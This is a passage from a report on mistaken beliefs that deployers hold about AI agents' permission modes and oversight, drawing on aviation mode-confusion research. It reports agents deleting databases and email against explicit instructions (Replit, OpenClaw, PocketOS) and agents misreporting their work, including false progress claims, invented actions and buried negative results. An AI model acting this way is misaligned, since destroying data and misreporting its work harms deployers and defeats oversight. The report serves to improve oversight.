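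A newly connected tool can have a similar effect. Codex always asks before a destructive action in a connected app if the app labels the action as destructive, so this protection depends on how the app's maker labeled the action. According to a table in *Modes and Governance*, a set of third-party course notes on Claude, even Manual mode approves actions through a connector set to "Always allow". If a colleague connected the accounts program with that setting last week, the office manager can no longer assume that Manual mode will show her every action before it happens.

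Finally, builders replace the model behind a mode without renaming the mode. The classifier behind auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described its design, and by November 2026 the default was Claude Sonnet 5. The newer model may well judge better, but it will decide some cases differently.

### Comparing the machine with the mental model

Engineers have a method for finding where a person's mental model of a system will fail. They describe the system as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the rules for how events move it between them. They describe a plausible mental model the same way, then run both on the same events and look for a point where they disagree.

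*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this to a surprise from a NASA simulator study. A crew had to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set that altitude, which armed a function to level the aircraft off there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot started the levelling-off phase, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. Because the function was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled off near 5,500. The only warning of this vulnerable state was that a label on the display had gone blank.

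Rushby assumed a pilot who believes that the function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives. He described the autopilot using only its four vertical modes and whether the function was armed. A program then tried every possible order of events and found a sequence that made the pilot's belief false. A designer can use such a sequence to see what to repair, whether by changing the system's behaviour, its signals or the training.

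Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel developed the comparison into a general test for three faults: the machine and the mental model end up in different modes, the machine can make a change that the mental model lacks, or the mental model includes a change that the machine will not make.

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, and a full description of a real system may have too many states to search. Rushby therefore leaves out irrelevant detail and tests beliefs a reasonable user might hold, for instance after reading the training material. He looks for faults and does not claim to prove that there are none.

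### A worked example

Take an invented agent with three permission modes. In Plan, it reads files and proposes changes. In Guarded, it edits files freely but asks before deleting one. In Free, it edits and deletes without asking. Four rules govern the changes between them:

1. Approving a plan moves the agent from Plan to Guarded.
2. Answering "Yes" to a deletion prompt allows that deletion and leaves the agent in Guarded.
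3. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" allows the deletion and moves the agent to Free.
4. Starting a new session returns the agent to Plan.

The office manager believes the agent has two modes, Planning and Working. She thinks that approving a plan starts Working, where the agent asks before every deletion, and that "don't ask again" refers to the file named in the prompt. She asks the agent to combine several old exports of the customer list into one file.

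| Step | What happens | Actual mode | Mode she assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes a plan | Plan | Planning |
| 2 | She approves it | Guarded | Working |
| 3 | The agent writes the combined list | Guarded | Working |
| 4 | The agent asks to delete an empty file, and she clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" | Free | Working |
| 5 | The agent corrects some postcodes in the combined list | Free | Working |
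| 6 | The agent deletes the 2019 export, which held delivery notes that it had not copied | Free | Working |

Her mental model of the agent becomes wrong at step 4, but she can see nothing that contradicts it until step 6. The agent edits without asking in both Guarded and Free modes, so step 5 looks the same in either and seems to confirm her mental model. The evidence at step 6 is the absence of a prompt, which she would notice only if she were expecting that particular prompt.

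The agent's three actual modes (Plan, Guarded and Free) and the two the deployer assumes (Planning and Working) make six possible pairs. A program that started with Plan and Planning and tried every event would reach three of them: Plan with Planning, Guarded with Working, and Free with Working. It would then check that the agent in each pair asks before deleting whenever the deployer expects it to. Free with Working fails this check, because the agent deletes without asking while she expects it to ask. She can reach that pair in two clicks, by approving the plan and then choosing "don't ask again" at the first deletion prompt.

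The builder could make the bad pair unreachable by having that button cover only the named file. Displaying the word "Free" would help only if she knew what it meant, and the same problem arose with "HOLD" in the Asiana cockpit.

Real products differ in the details. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should block the last deletion, because its default rules cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In accept-edits mode, the deletion would go through.

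### How people lose the rare rule

The office manager had never learned about Free mode, but people also forget rules they were once taught. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to predict what pilots would get wrong about the 737's automation. He wrote out the 44 rules by which four of the autopilot's modes turn on and off, and estimated that the full set might exceed 100 or even 200 rules. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong, so he also had to use a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions.

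Javaux proposed that memory simplifies these rules in two ways. The first, frequential simplification, depends on how often a pilot meets a rule and its conditions. Pilots entirely forget rules that seldom apply, and when a rule applies every day, they forget any condition that is nearly always met. For example, pressing the altitude-hold button makes the aircraft hold its altitude, provided it is not already following the glideslope down to the runway. Pilots use the button on most flights but hardly ever while following the glideslope, so they remember only that the button works. Javaux describes pilots on the glideslope pressing it repeatedly without result.

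The other process is inferential simplification. People look for a pattern that covers many rules, which saves memory, and then apply the pattern to cases that don't fit.

His explanation matches many of the gaps that Sarter and Woods found. But he took his frequencies from instructors' estimates, a method he calls inaccurate, and he collected many of the errors through informal observation and conversation. He also knew about the errors before he explained them, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

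Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined this account of memory with the state-machine method. They applied it to a surprise that occurred several times on the A320 in airline service. A crew who were too high would descend steeply, with the target altitude already set above them in case they had to abandon the landing. If they extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed fell below their actual speed. A protection then switched the autopilot to a mode that flew toward the target altitude, so the aircraft started to climb.

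Most pilots rarely or never see that protection act, so the researchers left it out of their imaginary pilot's mental model. The program found the unexpected climb. It found no fault in a version like the one Airbus later adopted, which keeps the original mode and reduces the rate of descent. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so the exercise can't show how many undiscovered surprises the method would catch.

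Overseers of agents probably simplify in the same ways, though this is inferred from pilots. An office manager who has seen 50 permission prompts in Manual mode may remember that "it asks first" and forget the mode. Overseers can just as easily infer a false pattern. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from permanently deleting files or emails in any mode, so someone who learned on that product could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Claude Code never permanently deletes anything either.

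Crow and colleagues call the simplest mental model a person can safely work with a "minimal safe mental model". Javaux asked seven instructors and test pilots to rate how dangerous it would be for an Airbus A340 pilot not to know each condition in 268 mode-change scenarios. They agreed about some conditions and differed widely about others. A similar list of what an office manager needs to know about an AI agent would be useful, but parts of the agent's behaviour would be hard to write down as rules.

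### Where the cockpit comparison fails

An engineer can list the modes of an aircraft's automation, and the same input in the same mode has the same effect. Much of an agent's permission system is similar, because ordinary software enforces the sandbox, the deny rules and the limits of a login. Aviation's lessons about mode errors, indirect mode changes and weak signals therefore apply here with little alteration. Builders could run Rushby's comparison on their own permission menus.

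*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists ways of running Claude Code and Codex beyond the permission modes, such as pursuing a goal until a condition is met, repeating a task in a loop, working in the background and starting on a schedule. These combine with the permission modes and affect whether anyone is present to answer a prompt.

Users can also put an agent into new states by typing ordinary sentences, and nobody can list all of those states in advance. Pilots have to learn many controls, but they do not have to guess how an autopilot will interpret a sentence. An instruction such as "Wait until I review" works like a mode, and its effect depends on the wording. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, typing "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) does not lift the block on force-pushing, because the message must name the branch to be overwritten.

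Agents also vary from run to run, so an overseer learns less from knowing the mode than a pilot does. Anthropic reports that an early version of the auto-mode classifier let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. The sample is small and the classifier has changed since. Still, an overseer of such a system could know that auto mode was on without knowing whether the next deletion would go ahead. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, explains that formal verification proves properties of a suitably scaled model of a system. No such model captures everything a language model might do, so a formal proof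 would not remove the uncertainty either.

Pilots and overseers of AI agents also differ in their training, though airlines did not teach pilots every mode. A training manager told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a set of basic modes in training and the rest of the system in service. But those pilots were qualified on one type of aircraft. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code ties particular behaviours to at least 20 versions of the software, so a rule that an overseer learned correctly may be out of date by the time she needs it.

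Limits enforced by ordinary software are therefore a better fit for a deployer without expertise than limits that depend on wording or on remembering the mode. If the agent's login has no permission to delete customer records, the agent cannot delete them, even after a context compaction, a model update or a careless click. But somebody at the hire firm would have to know that such a login is possible and ask for one.

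## What do deployers and users wrongly believe about AI agents?

Writing "never delete a customer" in an agent's standing instructions makes a deletion less likely, while giving the agent a login without permission to delete rules one out. The owner of the hire firm could write the instruction and wrongly consider the records safe. On most days the owner could not tell the two protections apart, because the agent deletes nothing under either.

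Researchers have little direct evidence that people mistake a prompt for a guarantee of what an agent will do. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied did not make this mistake, although they controlled agents mainly through prompts and one called a file of basic instructions "the most important asset". Several felt they had little control over what an agent did, and one complained that agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent".

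*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which non-experts expected a language model to understand and act on a plain description of what they wanted. When it didn't, they blamed the model's limits rather than their own wording. An agent's owner who expects this has no obvious reason to look for a permissions page.

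### Fixed rules or a colleague's common sense

People who are new to agents expect them to work like something familiar. Brachman and colleagues (2025) gave 24 employees of a large technology company an agentic chatbot that searched for information, and studied how the employees thought it worked. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 17 of them talked about search and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length, and were highly confident in wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues, who also discuss the study, report that users commonly expected the system to follow rigid rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup.

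A language model works with probabilities rather than fixed rules, so the same request can lead to different steps on different occasions. An overseer who expects fixed rules may infer a rule from a few similar results. If an agent merging contact records keeps the newer phone number in its first ten merges, an office manager may stop checking phone numbers. In the eleventh, the agent may keep the older number because it sits in a column called "main phone".

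People who have worked with AI agents can still picture them in different ways. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with multi-agent systems. Some compared the agents to software components, and one described small functions with "a very predictable output". Others pictured a team of experts, or a building site with a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter. The researchers did not test whether these comparisons led to mistakes, and a comparison does little harm to someone who knows its limits.

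Developers can't always rely on an agent to infer what they leave unsaid, as a colleague would. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the example of software for planning a journey with a break along the way. If asked for a stop at a particular place, an agent may only add that place to the route. The developer also wanted a setting for how long the stop would last, which a good programmer would have known to include without being told. At other times, developers explained too much, for instance by naming a programming language that any colleague would have taken for granted.

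In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) studied people closer to the office manager's position. They first reviewed 102 products that companies marketed as AI agents, excluding those for specialists such as programmers. The companies said these products could operate other software for the user, create documents, or find and analyse information. Of the 102, 98 retrieved information and 36 offered some form of automation.

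The researchers then watched 31 people try two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. None had used an agent before, although 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each person did two of three tasks, with about 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They thought aloud as they worked.

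Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well, as expected, since the researchers had picked tasks that the agents could do. They also liked the agents, with average usability scores ranging from 69 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. But many misunderstood what the agent needed from them or what it was doing.

One participant asked Operator for slides about bats and received pictures with very little text. He knew little about bats and could not have given a talk from them. Another participant described the problem as "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Operator also prompted people to press a "Take Over" button, sign in to Google Slides and then return control. One woman thought Operator was telling her to make the slides herself, and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

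Other participants expected too little initiative from the agent. They typed only the first step of a task, intending to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. This approach fails with an agent that completes whatever goal it receives, though it is sensible with a machine that waits for commands.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and the interviewer had to step in. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, so this particular fault is out of date, but newcomers who don't know how an agent normally behaves will still find it hard to recognise when one is stuck.

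### The plan as a record of the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers took when deciding how much of an agent's finished work to read: they relied on the agent's plan, relied on tests, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Developers who relied on the plan treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and otherwise ignored the steps, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Another wrote a series of detailed specifications for the model to "blindly follow."

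An agent makes its plan before it has worked with the data, and Passi and Singh point out that agents revise their plans as they run into errors and gaps. The plan a person approved may therefore not be the one the agent carried out. Reviewing a plan is still worthwhile, because a bad idea is easier to correct before the agent has acted on it.

A plan can also be accurate and still leave out the important decision. Suppose the hire firm's agent proposes to merge customers with the same surname and address, and the office manager approves. Sixty records have no address. If the agent treats two blank addresses as a match, it will merge every Smith in that group into one customer while still following its plan.

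### Written reasoning as a report of what happened

Agents usually explain themselves as they go, and developers who skimmed often read these explanations. One developer compared each piece of reasoning with the work that followed and was satisfied when the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check catches an agent whose work contradicts its explanation, but not an explanation that leaves something out.

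Another developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded very confident when they were wrong. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report that found OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, and defended those claims when users questioned them. o3 is old by now, but newer models can also misreport their work.

Even a simple progress message from an agent can be false. In one run from *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents on the analysis of microscope images, the agent wrote a complete analysis program in about three minutes, then ended its turn by saying the analysis was "still running across all 96 wells" (the small compartments of a laboratory plate). An agent cannot work after its final turn, so anyone who believed the message would have waited for results that were not coming.

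People may also learn what an agent can do by asking it for something and seeing what comes back. O'Brien and colleagues examined how well this worked with an early chatbot, using 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They identified 450 in which the user assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked, such as opening a link when it had no access to the web. The chatbot plainly refused in only a minority of these cases. In others, it qualified its answer or produced something that looked as if it had complied.

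Some of those users may just have been experimenting, and today's agents often can browse the web and run code. But an agent still has only the access its deployer has given it. If the office manager asks the agent to check customers against the accounts program, and nobody has connected that program, the agent may not tell her.

### Tests and plausible results as proof of the method

The developers' other main substitute for reading the code was checking that it passed tests. One had agents run agreed tests and show the results, because the results were easier to review than the code. Another thought people could treat the code as "a complete black box" if the quality of the tests was guaranteed. Several developers recognised that this shortcut was only as good as the tests, whose quality is hard to guarantee.

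In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, the agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group had passed a test of this kind, which compared only the final figures with the correct ones. Suppose that five flies move at average speeds of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second. The group's average is 10, and so is the third fly's. An agent that uses only the third fly passes, but if it picks any of the others next time, it will be wrong by at least 3 millimetres per second. "Numerically right but methodologically wrong" was a serious criticism because the scientists could not rely on the agent to get the next batch right.

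The laboratory's lead researcher also described an error that would be harder to see. One task was to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between the two kinds without adjusting the numbering, every label ends up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks normal.

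*BIABench* contains a similar failure on a larger scale. An agent reported that it had processed all 27 of its image stacks and counted 1,609 cell nuclei. The correct count was about eight times as high, because the agent had merged neighbouring nuclei. For each stack, it had produced a checking image that would have revealed the error, but it never looked at any of them. An overseer who saw these 27 images would have had good reason to think that a person or the agent had looked at them.

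Checking the numbers in an AI agent's report will not catch a conclusion that the work doesn't support. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), human raters checked five research papers written by AI systems and found one wrong number out of 618. The most common problem was claims that went beyond what had been tested. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined agents on 100 research tasks, also describes well-organised reports with believable figures but invalid methods. Agents often reported success and buried the negative results.

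The office manager faces the same risk with simpler material. If she knows that the customer list has about 300 duplicates, she may be reassured when the agent reports 300 merges. But the agent would report the same total if it had merged 50 pairs of different people and missed 50 real duplicates. She would have to open some of the merged records to find out whether that had happened.

Developers also trusted agents whose work they didn't know enough to check. One said that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer did read every line, and "they looked legit". The office manager would often be in this position. She knows the customers better than any developer could, but if the agent writes a short program to merge their records, she can't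 judge the program.

These developers did not necessarily all hold false beliefs. Dhanorkar and Passi disagreed at first about the shortcuts, which one saw as risky and the other as ways of coping. They eventually described them as imperfect but necessary, since agents produce more than people can read. Some developers adjusted their checks to the stakes. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" when making a demonstration. Developers can drop a shortcut for an important job if they know what it misses, but they have no reason to if they think a passed test proves the work correct.

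### Agreement as checking

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident in the result if they agreed. This can help, but the benefit depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently.

Suppose two agents are each wrong on 10 tasks in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one task in 100, and even then they may give different wrong answers. But if five of the 100 tasks have ambiguous instructions that mislead both agents, both will be wrong on at least those five and will probably give the same wrong answers. The hire firm's instruction to "clean up the customer list" is ambiguous in this way. Any agent might take a father and son at the same address for one person, and giving a second agent the same instruction does not remove the ambiguity.

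Deployers can also have one agent review another's work, and many products now include such a reviewer. The early adopters whom Naik and colleagues interviewed created agents with roles such as writer and reviewer, but one of them described errors that compounded when one agent's mistake became another's input. The reviewer in such a chain may check only whether the work follows from the material it received, and so miss a mistake in the material itself.

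*ScientistCrew* describes a crew of agents that writes, checks and polishes research papers. On the two tasks that both the crew and a single agent attempted, the crew made no numerical errors and the single agent made one. Yet each averaged 1.5 errors of all kinds per paper, and the crew produced about 90 times as much text. Two tasks are too few to settle the question, but the results don't support the idea that more agents will catch overstated claims.

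Being in a team can also make agents check less carefully. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this effect to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less often than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another did not reliably help.

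A deployer who sees a "reviewer agent" in a product should ask what it reads. If it reads only the first agent's summary, it has little chance of finding customer records that were wrongly merged, which it could find by opening the original records.

### A good trial as a forecast

A deployer may reasonably try an agent on a small job before giving it a large one, but it is a mistake to expect the large job to go equally well. None of these studies measured how many people expect this. One participant in Shome and colleagues' study was puzzled when a similar expectation proved wrong. Manus had quickly made him a set of slides, but it seemed to take longer to remove one block of text than to create the other seven slides.

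Passi and Singh watched members of the biology laboratory argue about what a successful trial would prove. The scientists could give an agent a minimal prompt, with the goal, the data and the kind of output they wanted, or a maximal prompt that also supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper programs. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test. Success would then be weak evidence of how the agent would perform for a colleague who typed a shorter request.

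A single good run doesn't show whether an agent would succeed with different wording, or whether it would succeed repeatedly with the same wording. At a hire firm, for example, the owner might spend an hour on the wording for a trial, while the office manager might type six words on a busy Friday.

Small trials are also weak evidence even when nothing changes. If the agent gets one merge in ten wrong and its mistakes are independent, it still has a 12% chance of getting 20 trial merges right in a row. It would make about 30 mistakes across the 300 duplicates in the full list. The office manager can learn more from a trial of 20 records by choosing difficult ones, such as relatives at one address, records with missing addresses and businesses that have changed their name.

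### Too little trust

Some participants in the study by Shome and colleagues made the opposite error and expected too little of the agents. Several thought starting again would be faster than asking for a small correction, because they did not believe the agent could make one. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working, but some people missed the message that explained this or feared that a new instruction would disrupt its work. Another participant lost confidence in Operator after seeing it write code, although code is a good way to make slides.

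Other doubts were sound. One person did not want to give an agent access to a Google account, and another questioned a rental car price of $10 a day. A third noticed that Manus had made up training courses. Nearly all the Manus users wanted to edit their slides before presenting them. These people could judge a finished product that resembled things they knew, even when they had little idea how the agent had made it.

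The same person can both trust and distrust an agent. One participant praised Manus for work that would have taken weeks by hand, but would still have planned a holiday manually first and compared the results. Deployers don't divide neatly into the credulous and the cautious, since someone who is careful with a password may not take the same care with a plan.

Distrust is a mistake when it keeps an agent from work it could do safely. If the hire firm refuses to give an agent any access to its customer list, the hundreds of duplicates stay there. With a read-only login, the agent could at least list the suspected duplicates, and the office manager could dismiss a bad guess in a few seconds. The researchers in these studies did not measure how much useful work is lost this way. They would also have missed organisations that reject agents altogether, because they studied people who were using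 one.

### Who the researchers studied

None of the studies followed an organisation that had little AI expertise and used an agent on its own accounts. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Naik and colleagues required participants to have at least intermediate knowledge of multi-agent systems, although five of the 13 had non-technical jobs. Brachman and colleagues studied people who worked for a technology company.

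Shome and colleagues came closest, since their participants were all new to agents. But 25 of the 31 had at least a bachelor's degree, students were the largest occupational group, and everyone had volunteered. They spent less than half an hour on a holiday plan or a set of slides, with an interviewer present, and a wrong answer could not delete customer records. They were also using the agents for themselves and were not responsible for supervising them for an employer.

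Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less expert people to struggle more than developers, which is plausible for beliefs about how agents work. If people who build software treat a plan as a record of what happened, an office manager with no reason to know better may well do the same. Their expectation is less certain for beliefs that depend on a profession's habits. An office manager has no test suite to trust too much, though she may trust a tidy spreadsheet instead. She also has an advantage over the developer who shipped code in an unfamiliar language, because she can recognise when a customer is wrongly missing from her records.

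The interviews are better evidence that a belief exists than of how common it is. Five of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 participants illustrate the reliance on plans, but this does not show that 29% of developers rely on them, let alone 29% of deployers. The interviewers did not ask everyone the same questions about their beliefs, and participants who did not mention a shortcut may still have used it. O'Brien and colleagues had more cases, but they had to infer beliefs from what anonymous people typed.

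A more direct study would adapt the method of Sarter and Woods, who asked pilots at quiet moments in a simulated flight what the automation would do next. Researchers could have an agent work on a copy of a small hotel's or charity's real records and ask the staff whether it would request permission before the next deletion, and whether it would still obey an instruction from an hour earlier. They could then compare the answers with what the agent did next.

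## Which mistaken beliefs predict that oversight will fail?

Many false beliefs about AI agents are harmless. If the office manager at the hire firm thinks the agent looks up its answers in an enormous table, her mistake will probably never harm the firm. It would be more dangerous for the owner to think that the instruction "never delete a customer" makes deletion impossible, because the firm could then lose hundreds of customer records.

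A false belief about agents is more dangerous when many deployers hold it, when agents act contrary to it, when nothing reveals the mismatch, and when the damage happens before anyone can intervene. The first three conditions resemble those Woods and Sarter found behind automation surprise. Timing is a separate condition because an agent can empty a database in seconds.

### A test, with invented numbers

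For a single job, the chance that a belief ends in lasting damage is a product of four probabilities:

b × a × h × d

- b is the chance that the person relying on the agent holds the belief.
- a is the chance that the agent then acts against it.
- h is the chance that nothing reveals this at the time.
- d is the chance that the damage is beyond repair by the time anyone can act.

People at the hire firm might believe that a written rule makes deletion impossible. They might also believe that the agent treats identical requests identically, so it will write every phone number in the same format. The numbers below are invented.

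| | "The written rule makes deletion impossible" | "Identical requests get identical treatment" |
|---|---|---|
| b, holds the belief | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| a, agent acts against it | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| h, nothing reveals it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| d, damage is lasting | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.004 | 0.0014 |

If 1,000 such firms each ran one job, about four would suffer lasting damage through the belief about the written rule, and one or two through the belief about identical treatment. Although the belief about identical treatment is more common here and agents contradict it ten times as often, it leads to less lasting damage because anyone scrolling through the list can see an oddly written phone number and correct it. A full comparison would also multiply each figure by the cost of the damage, which would widen the gap.

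Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the four conditions don't have to be independent, and in practice they won't be. An owner who trusts a written rule is more likely to give the agent a login that can delete records, which raises a. An office manager who trusts the agent's summary is less likely to open the records, which raises h.

The product also includes losses that people would have suffered without the false belief. A belief adds losses only by changing what people do, so its effect is the difference between the losses of people who hold it and those of people who know better. If the people who know better choose a login that cannot delete, they lose nothing, and the belief accounts for all four losses. If they give the agent the same login because the software offers no other, their better understanding may prevent very few losses.

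Nobody has measured all four probabilities for any belief about agents. The test can still rank beliefs roughly, using incidents to estimate h and d and laboratory studies to estimate a. There is hardly any evidence for estimating b.

### Four reported incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to a Fortune (2025) report based on his posts.

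Lemkin seems to have believed that a code freeze would hold. Fortune called the freeze a protective measure, but Replit did not enforce it. Two days later, Lemkin himself concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps of this kind, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent could change the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate it from the development database. Lemkin had typed the freeze as an instruction, so no indicator could show whether it was in force, and he discovered the loss only after the agent had ignored it.

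Lemkin then made a different mistake by believing the agent when it told him that nobody could restore the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

Separate databases would have prevented the deletion, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced them within days. Lemkin never published his exact prompts, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze. Still, he was in a similar position to the hire firm, since Replit was advertising to people with no coding skills.

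Summer Yue, who had much more expertise, directs alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 23 February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent began deleting anyway. It kept deleting after she sent stop messages from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

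Yue believed that her instruction would last for the whole job because the same routine had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The agent had permission to delete real mail. The instruction stopped working, probably because the software dropped it while condensing a long session, and nothing warned her. Read-only access to her mail would have prevented the loss, and a stop command that worked from her phone would have reduced it. Huang (2026) compares her case with Lemkin's in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* and observes that "neither interface treated the constraint as durable".

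Yue called her error a "rookie mistake". Her case shows that expertise in AI is not enough to prevent such errors, though one case cannot show that expertise is useless. She certainly knew that agents can disregard instructions. She also needed either to know how this product handled a large inbox or to have permissions in place that made that knowledge unnecessary.

In April 2026 an agent erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Anysphere made Cursor, the coding product involved, and Anthropic supplied the underlying model, but Mallett says that Anthropic operates Cursor. The distinction matters to a deployer who needs to know which company can change a permission setting.

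The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had broken rules against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. He had apparently expected those rules to hold during a routine task. But the agent had enough access to delete a whole database volume, the storage that holds the data, and did so while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. Its later account included the words "you never asked me to delete anything". The deletion took nine seconds, which is hardly long enough to read and understand a warning, so no cue could have helped much once it began. Credentials without permission to delete would have stopped it, as would a confirmation step enforced by the database service.

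PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Before that, Crane had said that three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest copy he could use at first was about three months old. A recent backup out of the agent's reach would have made d much smaller, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

The fourth incident probably did not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it erased the finished edit of a reality series. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim and an estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical failure but said it knew nothing about any AI. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 then investigated and blamed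 human error and a failed backup.

TV4 has published no logs, so outsiders have only its account and that of the unnamed sources. TV4's account is better evidence because it comes from a named executive describing the result of an investigation. If it is right, no agent was involved, and the harmful belief was that a working backup existed. In either version, staff had no cue that the backup had failed, because a backup can fail unnoticed until somebody tries to restore from it. A test restore would have exposed the failure. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the series, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

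### The agents' confessions

In each of the three confirmed cases, the agent produced a confession. Replit's agent wrote of a "catastrophic error of judgement", and Crane said the agent at PocketOS had listed the safety rules it had broken. Journalists quoted these statements as if they explained what had happened.

After the agent deleted her mail, Yue asked whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." The reply doesn't show whether the agent defied the instruction or no longer had it when it deleted the mail. If the software had dropped the instruction, the agent could not have been following or defying it. But Yue's question restated the instruction, so a contrite answer was likely in either case.

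An owner who reads such a confession may conclude that the agent understands its mistake and will not repeat it, but when Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong. They all happened to people in the technology business with large audiences, and a missing database is hard to overlook. If an agent wrongly merges the records of a father and son in the hire firm's customer list, the office manager may never find out, let alone post about it. Public incidents therefore under-represent the beliefs for which h, the chance that nothing reveals the mismatch, is highest.

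Retelling the incident also distorted it. PocketOS lost its database and got it back, but six months later Prada (2026) wrote in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* that an agent had basically wiped out an entire company by deleting its code.

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a larger collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has some of the same problems. It gathers 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. The classifier rated about 41% as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The published reports come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, whose users are more likely to be programmers than office managers. The collection shows that agents often exceed their instructions without much harm, but it cannot show how often this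 happens per job or in an ordinary office.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Unlike incident reports, laboratory studies can count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The broadest such study is *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

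For each task, the researchers listed the actions that would exceed the user's instruction. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the job without them. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. In one task, the user wanted help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the right fix.

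Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software.

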